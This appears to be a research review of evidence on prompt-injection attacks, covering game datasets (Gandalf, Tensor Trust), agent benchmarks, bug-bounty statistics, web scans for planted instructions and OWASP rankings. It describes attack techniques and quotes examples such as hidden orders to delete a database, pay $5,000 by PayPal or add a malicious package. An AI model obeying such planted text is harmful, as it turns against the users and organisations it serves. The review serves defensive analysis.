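The long instruction stopped 93 per cent of attackers and wrongly blocked almost nobody. But GPT-4's typical answer to a harmless prompt was about 15 per cent shorter with it than without any defence, which suggests that users got worse answers even when nothing was blocked. Pfister and colleagues put more work into this instruction than into the second model call, and they warn against concluding that one type of defence is better than another. For the first three weeks, a bug also put a wrong password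 next to the right one in the open-ended version of the instruction. They doubt that this mattered much but did not investigate.

Sessions also show how attackers adapt. Against GPT-4 in the open-ended setting, successful players needed an average of 1.4 prompts at level A, 34 at C3 and 87 at D. Trying each stored attack once would miss most of this persistence.

Few people beat the combined defence, but the exact share is unclear. Pfister and colleagues report that, of those who played level D, 2.9 per cent beat it in the open-ended setting, 6.3 per cent in the summarising setting and 6.4 per cent in the wizard setting. The attacker failure rates they report imply higher success rates. In the wizard setting, for example, the failure rates at level D were 78, 80 and 88 per cent for the three models, so 12 to 22 per cent of sessions succeeded.

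The lower percentages may count some people who never reached level D. In the open-ended setting, 0.7 per cent of all players beat D and 24.4 per cent supposedly solved all the middle levels. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.9 per cent. But the failure rates at C3 are too high for 24.4 per cent of players to have beaten it, so that figure probably includes people who solved only one or two of the middle levels. The share of all players who beat D, which avoids this problem, was 0.7 per cent in the open-ended setting, 0.4 per cent in the summarising setting and 1.0 per cent in the wizard setting.

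All these success rates come from 2024 models with deliberately simple defences, so they are of little use for predicting how a current model with a commercial guardrail would do. The comparisons between defences and settings may hold up better, but the players were partly self-selected because anyone could switch back to the original game. When Lakera offered the randomised version to everyone, only about 30 per cent of prompts went to it.

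### Narrower applications are harder to attack

Players solved fewer levels when the application had a narrower purpose. With GPT-4, they solved an average of 1.73 levels in the open-ended setting, 1.37 in the wizard setting and 1.28 in the summarising setting. The order was the same with the other two models. Pfister and colleagues take this as encouraging evidence for domain restriction, which means limiting an application to its intended task.

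I would expect a support chatbot to benefit in the same way, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The word filter and the second model's rules also differed between the settings, so the narrower purpose was not the only change. Pfister and colleagues ran their harmless prompts only in the open-ended setting, so they did not measure how much the defenses hindered users of a narrower application.

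The setting also affected which techniques worked. Pfister and colleagues sorted the attacks into nine overlapping categories, including persuasion, disguised input, requests for partial information, and attempts to cancel earlier instructions. After they adjusted for differences in model and level, attempts to cancel earlier instructions succeeded about half the time against the summariser but only about a fifth of the time against the open-ended chatbot. This is probably because a chatbot already treats the player's message as a request, whereas a summariser has to be made to do so. A vendor that collected attacks only from chatbots might therefore underrate the technique that matters most for applications that read documents.

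The collection is varied, but less so than its size suggests. About 246,000 of the 279,675 prompts are unique, though many of these are small variations that the same player tried in succession.

### Combining defences and ending sessions early

To find out whether the three middle defences caught the same attacks, Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt from each middle-level session in the open-ended and wizard settings. They removed duplicates and any prompt that level B's weak instruction already stopped, then submitted the rest to all three defences.

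Of these attacks, 87 per cent were blocked by at least one of the three defences, but only 14.5 per cent were blocked by all three. The defences evidently miss different attacks, which is a good reason to combine them. Some of the remaining 13 per cent may also have failed, because the software recognised a block by stock phrases of refusal and would not have counted a reply that changed the subject.

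A developer still has to decide how many defences must object before the application blocks a message. Pfister and colleagues score each rule with the formula

V = (1 − λ) × AFR + λ × SCR

where:

- AFR is the attacker failure rate.
- SCR is the session completion rate.
- λ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the developer cares about users compared with security.

A strict rule that blocks a message when any one defence flags it gives an AFR of 0.87 and an SCR of 0.62 on the suspicious-looking harmless prompts. A lenient rule that requires all three to flag it gives 0.15 and 0.99. With both goals weighted equally (λ = 0.5), the strict rule scores about 0.75 and the lenient rule 0.57. At λ = 0.75, the lenient rule scores higher, at 0.78 against 0.68. In both cases a rule between these two scores best, at 0.79 and 0.85 respectively.

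An application can also use the history of a session. Most players trigger a defence several times before they find a prompt that works, so the application could end the session after a set number of flags. Pfister and colleagues tested this on the hardest cases, successful sessions whose final prompt got past all three defences. Ending the session after three flags from the combined defence would have stopped 75 per cent of them.

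The cost to ordinary users depends heavily on what they write about. If a defence wrongly flags each harmless message with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a conversation of L messages survives a limit of three flags is

(1 − p)ᴸ + Lp(1 − p)ᴸ⁻¹ + ½L(L − 1)p²(1 − p)ᴸ⁻²

The three terms are the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags. For the combined defence with GPT-4, p was 1.9 per cent on ordinary prompts, so the rule would cut off fewer than one in 1,000 conversations of ten such messages. On suspicious-looking prompts, p was 26.3 per cent, and the rule would cut off about half of ten-message conversations. Few people would send ten such prompts in a row, but customers who repeatedly ask an IT helpdesk about passwords might come close.

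Pfister and colleagues also assume independence, which probably understates the effect on legitimate users, because someone whose harmless request triggers a flag is likely to rephrase it and trigger another. The 75 per cent figure is probably too optimistic as well, because the players had no reason to avoid flags. An attacker who knew about the limit could experiment more cautiously or open a new account.

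### A game in which players write the defences

Lakera wrote all of Gandalf's defences, but *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a web game in which players wrote both the defences and the attacks. Each player protects an account at a simulated bank with an opening passage, a secret access code and a closing passage. GPT-3.5 Turbo is supposed to output "access granted" only when someone enters the code.

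The attacker can't see the code or the two passages. The game inserts the attacker's text between the passages and sends everything to the model. If the model grants access, the attacker takes a share of the account's money. If not, the defender earns a small amount. Players can save a defence only if their own code opens the account, so nobody can win by refusing everyone.

Toyer and colleagues released 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences, with an ID number for each player and a timestamp for each attack. Researchers can therefore see which defence an attack faced and reconstruct everything a player tried, in order. As in Gandalf, each attack is labelled by its outcome, but here an attacker can succeed either by overriding the defence directly or by getting the model to reveal the code and then entering it.

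Of the attacks, 69,906 are distinct, so about 45 per cent are exact repeats. Top players had found they could get rich by using the same attack on many weakly defended accounts. To encourage variety, Toyer and colleagues ranked the accounts and restricted attacks on lower-ranked ones, for example by banning vowels. Some of the variety in the data therefore comes from the rules of the game, and a criminal whose attack already works would have no reason to rewrite it in these ways.

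Players also learned from each other by reading successful attacks on their own accounts and borrowing the techniques. Over nine weeks, the most popular approach shifted from simply asking, to a particular kind of role-play, to a rare token that confused GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the token, players exposed a real weakness that few people would have thought to test, but it was a quirk of one model, so a detector trained to recognise it might do little to protect applications built on other models.

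Some attacks worked on more than one model. Toyer and colleagues randomly paired promising attacks with good defences and kept the pairs in which the attack worked on at least two of three models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant 1.2 and PaLM 2). After manual checks, 775 attacks that overrode the defence and 569 that extracted the code remained. Because they chose pairs that worked on more than one model, their results show that attacks can transfer but not how often they do. They also tried several of the players' strategies on real applications and found that the strategies made attacks easier to construct.

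### From passwords to agents

Agents are applications whose model acts in several steps and can use other software, which gives attackers many more goals than extracting a password. For *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) used a game to collect 194,331 unique attacks on ten kinds of agent. Most of the researchers work at Lakera, and two work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

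They used "threat snapshots" rather than building complete agents. Each snapshot freezes an agent just before one call to its model. It contains everything the model would receive at that moment, the place where the attacker's text goes, and a way to score the result from 0 to 1. In one example, a coding assistant reads a file of project rules that an attacker has altered to try to make it add a malicious package to the code it writes.

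A model keeps no memory between calls, so the application sends it the whole history each time. Testers can therefore recreate a snapshot of any moment in an agent's work without running the earlier steps. Bazinska and colleagues argue that testers can break a longer attack into a chain of snapshots, but their benchmark covers only single steps.

Their classification of attackers' goals is much broader than a password game allows. It includes stealing data, inserting content, manipulating decisions, making the service unavailable, taking over tools or systems, and bypassing content rules. Each of the ten agents comes in three versions. The first has minimal security instructions, the second has more detailed ones and often a larger amount of harmless text around the attack, and the third adds a check in which the same model judges the exchange.

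This breadth makes the labels less certain than a check of whether a player guessed the password. In the coding example, another language model may have to judge whether the assistant added the package or planned to add it, and that judgement can be wrong.

Bazinska and colleagues used the attacks to test 34 models, running each attack several times because a model's answers vary. Models were more secure when they reasoned before answering, but larger models were not consistently more secure than smaller ones. The second result is useful for developers who assume the biggest model is the safest, though the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

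Replaying stored attacks is easier than running a new game for every model, but it removes the adaptation that made the game valuable. Players developed their attacks by watching how particular models responded. A model they never faced has an advantage in the replay that it would lose against a live attacker, so the benchmark is better evidence of weakness than of strength.

### What bug bounties pay for

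A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who find and report flaws in an organisation's products. The organisation lists the systems that they may attack. HackerOne, one of the largest companies in this business, runs programmes for other organisations. Unlike a game, a bounty programme exposes real applications that use real data, and participants can choose their own targets within the rules.

Bug bounties have no password to confirm success, so someone has to check each report. In HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, the company's director of triage, Jewel Timpe, says that AI-written reports can seem valid on the surface and that a person still has to decide whether the flaw is real. According to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), only 49 per cent of the reports from fully automated tools were valid. In a 2026 survey, security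 leaders estimated that validating one critical finding took 30 hours on average.

On 1 October 2025, HackerOne (2025) announced its best-known statistic about prompt attacks, that valid reports of prompt injection had risen by 540 per cent. Knowles (2025), in *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks*, reported this as a rise in attacks rather than valid reports, and one of HackerOne's own headings also referred to attacks.

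HackerOne's full report compares the number of valid vulnerability reports in 2024 and 2025 under "Prompt Injection", a category in a widely used list of risks from the security organisation OWASP. The full report as a whole covers July 2024 to June 2025. Each vulnerability report describes a weakness that an invited researcher found and a check confirmed. The count does not include attacks by criminals, so it would stay the same however often they used a reported weakness.

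A 540 per cent rise in prompt-injection reports means that there were 6.4 times as many as before, but this could be a rise from 10 to 64 or from 1,000 to 6,400. The number of programmes also grew. HackerOne counted 1,121 that either allowed attacks on AI systems or had received a valid AI report, 3.7 times as many as a year earlier. Prompt-injection reports per programme therefore rose by about 73 per cent (6.4 / 3.7 = 1.73). Valid AI reports of all kinds rose by 210 per cent, but fell by about 16 per cent per programme.

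The share of surveyed researchers who focused on AI systems also rose, from 9 to 19 per cent. Total rewards for valid AI reports rose by 339 per cent, which works out at about 42 per cent more per report. With more targets, more researchers and better pay, reports could have risen sharply even if applications had not become easier to attack. But the bounty hunter Justin Gardner told HackerOne that companies had connected AI to far more of their important functions in the past year, and he thinks many of the vulnerabilities come from those connections.

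The next year's figures are hard to compare. HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) says that valid AI reports grew by 222 per cent in two years. If both percentages are right, reports grew by 210 per cent in the first year and only about 4 per cent in the second. But the definitions have probably changed. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague says that the number of programmes that allow attacks on AI doubled in two years, although HackerOne had previously reported that it nearly quadrupled in one.

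The categories seem to have changed too. The 2026 summary highlights a 557 per cent rise in reports of system prompt leakage, in which a model reveals its developer's instructions. The 2025 chart had no such category, so HackerOne may have filed similar reports under prompt injection or sensitive information. Comparing the two editions does not reliably show how the frequency of prompt attacks has changed.

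Bounties give researchers a reason to look for new techniques. Sprague told Zorz that automated tools now find familiar kinds of flaws easily, so organisations have less reason to pay people for them. In HackerOne's survey, 68 per cent of researchers said that AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs with higher rewards. This helps vendors looking for zero-days, but it distorts the record of everything else. Reports of an old technique may decline because finding it no longer pays, even though criminals still use it.

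## Attacks observed in live applications and on the open web

Game players and bounty hunters are invited to attack. Evidence about uninvited attacks has to come from the records of live applications, or from the web pages, emails and documents where attackers leave text for other people's assistants to read. Guardrail vendors hold many of the live records but publish little from them. Cisco, for example, gave no figures for how often its customers are attacked. Anyone can search the public web, so the most detailed evidence about uninvited attacks concerns instructions planted on web pages. In March and April 2026, three companies and a group of mostly academic researchers published findings on such instructions.

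A planted instruction proves only that someone wrote it. Most of these reports don't establish whether any assistant read or obeyed it.

### How common planted instructions are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) is the only one of the four reports that estimates how much of the web carries such instructions. The estimate is based on a search of about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages a month. That half contained 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

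Running a trained detector over that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt attacks. They took known phrases from research papers and security blogs, then made variants by swapping words for common alternatives. Tutorials and news articles contain the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the matches, judging similar ones in groups. They kept only text that functions as an instruction to an automated system, which left 12,075 of the 27,860 matches, or 43 per cent.

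These instructions were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The page count depends heavily on a few site owners, because a line in a site's standard layout appears on every page. One instruction, which asks the model for a story on some topic, appears on 1,463 pages across two hosts.

The true figures are higher by an unknown amount. A phrase list can miss instructions in other languages, disguised text and unfamiliar wording, so this method is least likely to find new techniques, which are of most interest to a guardrail vendor. Common Crawl also lacks most pages behind a login, and a malicious site can show its instruction only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else.

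Khodayari and colleagues also searched for their phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. This added 3,312 instructions, for a total of 15,387. Because they retrieved only matching results from these services, the additions make the collection more varied but can't be used to estimate how common such instructions are.

### Website owners and scrapers

Most of the people who plant these instructions run the site or contribute to it, so they are not attackers in the usual sense. In the Common Crawl data, site operators planted 81 per cent of the instructions, and contributors such as people posting job advertisements planted 18 per cent. Visitors left only 220 instructions, or 1.8 per cent, in comments and similar text. This helps defenders, who can block a site whose owner plants instructions but can hardly block a whole forum because of one comment.

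The researchers inferred one or more purposes for each instruction, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the system that reads the page, mostly by asking for nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
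| Promoting a business, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and the next two purposes as defensive, but the two categories are hard to separate. The whole collection covers 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 of them must have both disruptive and protective instructions. The most common instruction is to return random numbers. A website owner who is tired of AI companies copying the site has as good a reason to write that as to write a copyright notice.

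A request for random numbers is still a prompt attack, but website owners see the scraper as the attacker. This dispute between website owners and scrapers accounts for much of the total of 15,387, which matters when the total is quoted as a number of attacks. Theft of secrets accounts for fewer than one in 1,000.

Google found a similar mixture in its own search of Common Crawl, published in April 2026. Each monthly snapshot it used contains 2 to 3 billion pages. Google searched for popular attack phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each match and whether the text was out of place on the page. People then checked the results.

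Google sorted most of what it found into six categories:

- harmless pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone
- helpful guidance for assistants that summarise the page
- attempts to make assistants favour a business
- attempts to keep AI agents away
- theft of data
- destruction, such as commands to delete every file on the user's machine

One website tried to keep agents away by luring them to a page that streams text endlessly.

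Google's post labels only theft and destruction as malicious. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* summarised the same findings but also classed search manipulation and some attempts to deter agents as malicious. A reader who knows only that article could misunderstand any figure for "malicious" cases.

Helpful guidance for AI agents appears even on a security company's website. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report on planted instructions, opens with a notice telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. A search for text addressed to AI agents would flag that page, and a reviewer would then have to decide how to classify it.

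### What security companies report

Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filters and other security products. Its report, based on the company's telemetry, is much more alarming than Google's. Unit 42 concludes that criminals are using indirect prompt injection, whereas Google mostly saw individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks.

The best evidence for Unit 42's view is a page it first reported in December 2025. The page advertises "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments, and in one example the team counted 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Some were in white text on a white background or in letters of zero size. Others used encoded text, several languages or a script that assembles the instruction after the page has loaded. The scammer, who labelled the layers in the page's code, was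 clearly after money, expected an AI reviewer and worked to get past it. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advertisement checker in real use.

Unit 42 counts 22 distinct techniques for building such attacks. Many hide text on a page or disguise its characters, and the scam page alone illustrates a large share of them. Their effect on a detector depends on its input. If an application extracts a page's text before scanning it, a sentence in white letters looks like any other, but an encoded sentence still looks different. The wording of the attacks varied much less. Social engineering, such as a false claim of authority, accounted for 85.2 per cent of the methods that Unit 42 recorded for getting past a model's safeguards. The older attacks used to train detectors probably include many examples of social engineering, so not all 22 techniques should be counted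 as zero-days.

Unit 42's summary of trends gives percentages but not the number of cases or the period they cover. The most common intents were irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), data destruction (14.2 per cent) and getting past content moderation (9.5 per cent). Six, three and two cases out of 21 could produce almost the same percentages, as could a sample of thousands, so data destruction might account for three web pages or several hundred.

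The shares also differ a lot from those in the academic study. The study's closest equivalent to data destruction is an instruction to run a harmful command, which accounts for 157 of its 15,387 instructions, or 1 per cent. Unit 42 found 37.8 per cent of its prompts in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues found that 87 per cent of theirs were invisible to a person reading the page. About half of their collection is in HTTP headers, which servers send with a page but browsers don't display. Both sets of percentages could be accurate, since they come from different searches, and a company whose products look for dangerous websites will presumably find more of them.

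Part of the disagreement is about what "severe" means. Unit 42 rates severity by the harm an instruction would do if an agent carried it out, because it can rarely see which attacks succeed. It therefore rates a hidden line telling any AI that reads it to delete its database as critical. Google found similar commands and thought them unlikely to work. Both judgements are reasonable, but Unit 42's critical ratings reflect what attackers were trying to do, not whether they succeeded.

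The security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week as Google. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani started with live pages that contained one of four well-known attack phrases. He describes ten of these pages in detail but does not say how many pages the company searched, over what period, or how many matches it rejected.

Several of the ten look less threatening on a second reading. Sewani classifies one as theft of an API key, a password that lets one program use another. But the same hidden text also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the secret answer in a security training puzzle, so the page may well be such a puzzle. Another page contains a hidden instruction to write a poem about corn, and a third contains one to repeat the word "cows" in the summary.

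The most worrying case is a hidden request to send $5,000 to a particular PayPal account, with steps for completing the payment. Sewani considers it ready for immediate use because it is so specific, but a prankster could write equally specific instructions, and he reports no payment. The website also appears in Unit 42's list, so adding up the cases in the two reports would count it twice.

### What shared wording proves

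Sewani noticed the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". If so, attackers could use their shared tools to spread a new technique quickly.

Shared wording is common. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions they collected into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95 per cent of the collection. The request for random numbers appears on 373 hosts. But shared wording doesn't require a criminal organisation, because website owners can copy an amusing or useful line from a blog post.

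One template, which instructs the model to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, looks like the work of a tool. It occurs 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts, almost exactly once per host. One HTTP header carries 1,022 instructions across 1,017 hosts, so the two groups are probably largely the same. The most likely explanation is a single operator or a piece of software that adds the header to every site it runs. Google also found an elaborate promotional prompt that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written. These examples support Sewani's idea that people use tools to plant instructions, but these tools seem meant to annoy scrapers and promote businesses. According to Help Net Security, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

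So much repetition helps vendors, because a few dozen signatures could catch most of the collection. However, the search method exaggerates the repetition, because it looks for known phrases and misses texts that are worded differently. Even so, 144 of the 363 templates appeared only once, which suggests that the phrase list misses many more rare ones.

### Whether the instructions work

None of the three companies measured how often the planted instructions succeed. Khodayari and colleagues did, in a simple test. They drew 100 different instructions at random, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 language models to summarise each page. Every model received the page in four forms:

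- plain text, with all the markup removed
- HTML, the code of the page
- the raw response, which includes the HTTP headers
- a snapshot that describes the page as a browser displays it

This gave 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising, and it had in 81 trials, or 1.6 per cent.

| Form of the page | Instruction followed | No usable answer |
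|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The format of the page mattered a great deal. Khodayari and colleagues think plain text is the riskiest format because it removes the clues that a passage was hidden. The page's code shows that a sentence has a font size of zero, but in plain text the same sentence looks like part of the article. Developers often strip pages down to plain text to save money and space, which may make indirect attacks easier.

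The figures for HTML and raw responses are low partly because these forms are long, and some models reached their length limits before producing an answer. Those failures are not evidence that the models resisted an attack.

Small models did worst, following 8 per cent of the planted instructions in plain text. The closed-source models, which included OpenAI's GPT, followed 0.6 per cent across all four forms and pointed out the planted instruction in 25 per cent of trials. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it.

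These rates are a useful check on the more dramatic reports, but they don't transfer directly to live applications. The models could only write summaries, so the test can't show whether an agent with access to a bank account would make a payment. An instruction in an HTTP header would normally reach the model only in the raw response, so some trials of the other forms probably contained no instruction. The success rate for instructions that a model reads could be higher. But many live applications have a guardrail or other protection that the test lacked.

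The test also measured attacks found on the web, most of which are crude. Unlike a player of Gandalf, the owner of a web page usually doesn't see the model's answer and may leave the same text in place for years. A low success rate for such text is weak evidence of how often an attacker who can experiment on the target first would succeed.

### Whether attacks are increasing

The most quoted figure from these reports comes from Google, which repeated its search on several editions of Common Crawl and found that the number of malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace the number would triple in a year (1.32⁴ = 3.04).

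Google did not publish the counts behind the percentage. The increase could easily be chance if cases rose from 25 to 33, but not if they rose from 2,500 to 3,300, unless most of the new cases came from a few sites. This could happen because one owner can put the same instruction on hundreds of pages. The snapshots also range from 2 to 3 billion pages, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for their size. If the later snapshot was a third larger, that alone would produce about a third more cases.

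The rise, if real, is in the volume of attacks and not in new techniques. Google saw few advanced attacks. It did not find significant use of the data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and it concluded that attackers had not yet adopted that research on a large scale. It expects this to change soon, because AI agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use agents of their own to cut their costs. This prediction is sensible, but it rests more on general reasoning about attackers' incentives than on the scan's results.

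To study how old the instructions were, Khodayari and colleagues retrieved older copies of the Common Crawl pages where they had found an instruction in October 2025. The copies came from the Internet Archive.

| Age of the copy | Pages with a copy | Copies that already had a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 66% |

Most of what the scan found was therefore more than a year old. A guardrail vendor that added all of it to its training data in late 2025 would mainly have been adding old attacks. The table can't show whether the total grew, because it includes only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025 and leaves out those whose owners had removed one by then. It could look the same if as many instructions had disappeared as appeared.

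Trends in a vendor's telemetry are even harder to interpret. A guardrail's log contains the attacks the guardrail flagged, plus any an analyst went looking for. If the vendor improves its detector or signs up more customers, the number of recorded attacks will rise even if attackers do nothing new. Google avoided part of this problem by repeating its scan on different editions of the same archive. A company that reports a growing number of blocked attacks would also need to state how many prompts it scanned, for how many customers, and with which version of its detector.

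Publishers' interests probably affect which examples they choose and how they describe them. Unit 42 and Sewani both end by naming the products that protect their companies' customers, and Google uses its post to describe its own defences. This doesn't make the examples false, since anyone can check a web page, but words such as "weaponized" deserve some scepticism when applied to a page that contains instructions to write a poem about corn.

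### First on OWASP's list, with few recorded incidents

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten most serious risks to language-model applications. Prompt injection ranked first again, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone.

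Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains how both can be true. Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. For this one, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, so first place mainly reflects how worried practitioners are.

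OWASP attributes the gap to what it calls a defence effect. It says security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few clean examples reach a public database and the count understates the danger. Invicti, which sells security testing, goes further and says low counts mean the defences are working.

The defence effect is plausible but hard to test with the incident data, because a low count could mean either that defenders are stopping many serious attacks or that there are few to stop. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom of the risks, while the incidents put it near the top, and OWASP took the high count as a sign that people underestimate the danger. OWASP may be right in both cases, but if a high count and a low count can each mean that a risk is serious, the counts need support from another source.

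Evidence from the open web fits the simpler explanation that attackers have done little harm so far. The instructions planted in web pages are rare, mostly crude and often defensive, and unguarded models ignored nearly all of them, so we don't need to credit defences to explain why they cause few incidents. However, this argument covers only public web pages. EchoLeak arrived by email, so a scan of Common Crawl would never find an attack like it.

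The remaining explanation is that harm occurs but goes unnoticed or unreported. An assistant that follows a hidden instruction to leak a file may still give its user an ordinary-looking summary. If the company discovers the leak, it may have no duty to disclose it. Public vulnerability databases are also unlikely to include such events, since they mainly record flaws in products. When a stranger's text misleads a company's internal assistant, there may be no product flaw to record.

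Classification could also hide some cases. Infosecurity Magazine says OWASP's excessive agency category, which rose from sixth to third place, covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs. If a planted instruction makes an agent delete documents, a reviewer could reasonably file the incident under excessive agency. An attack that exposes private data could likewise be filed under sensitive information disclosure, which came second.

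HackerOne's bounty reports show that people find working attacks when they look for them, and a confirmed report need not enter a public database. The low count is therefore unlikely to be due to a lack of weaknesses. It is still possible that few criminals have exploited them, perhaps because stealing a password remains easier.

Guardrail vendors could do the most to settle the matter. If the defence effect is real, their logs should contain many capable attacks on live applications that a guardrail stopped. They could publish how many of these they blocked per million prompts, and the share that a human reviewer confirmed, without revealing any customer's conversations. Those figures would leave out attacks that got through unnoticed, but they would show whether defenders are blocking many attacks or few.

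## How fast a new attack is found, copied and fixed

Even good figures for blocked attacks would not show how long customers go unprotected when a new attack appears. That depends on how quickly attackers take up the attack and how quickly defenders respond, so it helps to separate four intervals:

- from the publication of an attack to the first attempt to use it
- from an attack's first success to its use by other people
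- from a report of a weakness to its fix
- from an attack's first use to protection for every customer

A large dataset exists only for the time between an attack succeeding and others copying it, and that data comes from a game. For fixes, there are individual cases with dates. The evidence on first attempts is a vendor's remark. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the time to full protection.

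### From publication to the first attempt

David Haber, Lakera's chief executive, told The Stack (2024) that when Anthropic publishes a paper on a new kind of attack, people try it on Gandalf "just minutes after publication".

This is plausible, because anyone can paste a published prompt into a free game. But Haber named no paper and gave no count of attempts, and his company, Lakera, sells protection against such attacks. In the same interview he credited the game with a large portion of Lakera's business. Lakera could support the claim by publishing when the first matching prompt arrived for each of a few well-known papers.

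A player also loses nothing by trying an attack in a game. Google's search of the web found no significant use of the data-stealing prompts published in 2025. If both observations are right, a new attack may reach a public game months before anyone plants it on websites in large numbers. A vendor that runs such a game would have time to prepare, which is about the best case for crowd-sourced attack data.

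Security companies have measured something similar for ordinary software flaws. VulnCheck keeps a catalogue of flaws with evidence of real attacks. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 884 flaws for which this evidence first appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited 256 of them (28.96 per cent) on or before the day the flaw's CVE entry came out, compared with 23.6 per cent in 2024.

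These are percentages of exploited flaws, which are a small minority of all flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added about 1.4 flaws to its catalogue for every 100 new CVE entries. Garrity also notes that not every flaw exploited on the day of its CVE entry is a zero-day. The software maker may have announced it earlier, for example. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), omits both qualifications. VulnCheck itself published the CVE entries for 81 of the 884 flaws. If attackers were already using those flaws when it did so, this will have raised the percentage.

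The rise did not last. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts the figure for the first half of 2026 at 23.43 per cent of 495 flaws. Yet the median time between a flaw's CVE entry and its addition to VulnCheck's catalogue fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) uses the US government's shorter catalogue of exploited flaws and gives a median of 5 days for 2025, down from 8.5. VulnCheck's 2025 median is probably so much longer because its catalogue includes many older flaws.

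The apparent speed of attackers depends heavily on which flaws one counts, even when each flaw has a number and a publication date. New prompt techniques usually have neither. VulnCheck found 28 exploited flaws in AI systems in the first half of 2026, but the attacks it describes in detail, on the workflow tool LangFlow, look like conventional break-ins in which the attackers stole login details and installed software to mine cryptocurrency.

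### How quickly players copied a successful attack

The best evidence on copying comes from Tensor Trust, a game in which players defend simulated bank accounts and attack each other's. Players could open a history of the attacks on their own account, with the full text of each attack, the model's reply and the amount stolen. The history was meant to help them repair their defences, but it also let them copy any attack that had beaten them. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied whether players used it to repair their defences or to copy attacks.

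The analysis covers all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and the rest were tests that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area.

Active players both receive and make more attacks, and a popular attack may reach a player by another route, so counting how often players reused attacks they had received would be misleading. Chen and colleagues therefore matched each received attack with up to five texts that the player had never used and did not receive in the following two weeks. Other players had sent these texts in the previous 24 hours to different accounts with the same model and a similar balance.

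| Attack text | Reused by the player against someone else within a week |
|---|---|
| Received, and it succeeded | 10.0% |
| Received, and it failed but revealed the access code | 7.4% |
| Received, and it nearly succeeded | 1.0% |
| Received, and it failed | 0.72% |
| Matched text that the player never received | 0.03% |

Copying was fast. Of all the reuse of successful attacks that occurred within two weeks, 81 per cent occurred within the first day.

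In the near-successes, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued with other words, so the game scored the attack as a failure. A research assistant who did not know the study's purpose read a sample of these replies and judged that 98 per cent granted access at least partly. Players still reused these attacks hardly more often than plain failures, so they seem to have copied attacks that the game had scored as successes.

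The 10.0 per cent is an average over very different players. After 61 per cent of received attacks, the recipient attacked nobody in the following week. Among recipients who had made at least 50 attacks in the week before, reuse was 17.4 percentage points more likely after a successful attack than after a failed one, compared with only 0.4 points among those who had made none. Hardly anyone took up attacking because of what they had received, as only six of the 3,244 players who attacked others used a received text for their first attack.

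Chen and colleagues also found that copied attacks were more likely than other attacks to succeed as hijacks, in which the attacker gets the model to grant access directly instead of first extracting the code. Texts that the attacker had received before first using them made up 8.9 per cent of attacks but 23.2 per cent of successful hijacks. They worked 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for texts that the attacker was the first to submit.

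The 23.2 per cent figure is based only on the order of events, and a player who received a text in the game might also have seen it in a chat group. To check for this, Chen and colleagues looked at other texts that the same attacker had sent to other people. Players did not adopt these more often than the matched texts, which makes it less likely that they were learning from the attacker outside the game.

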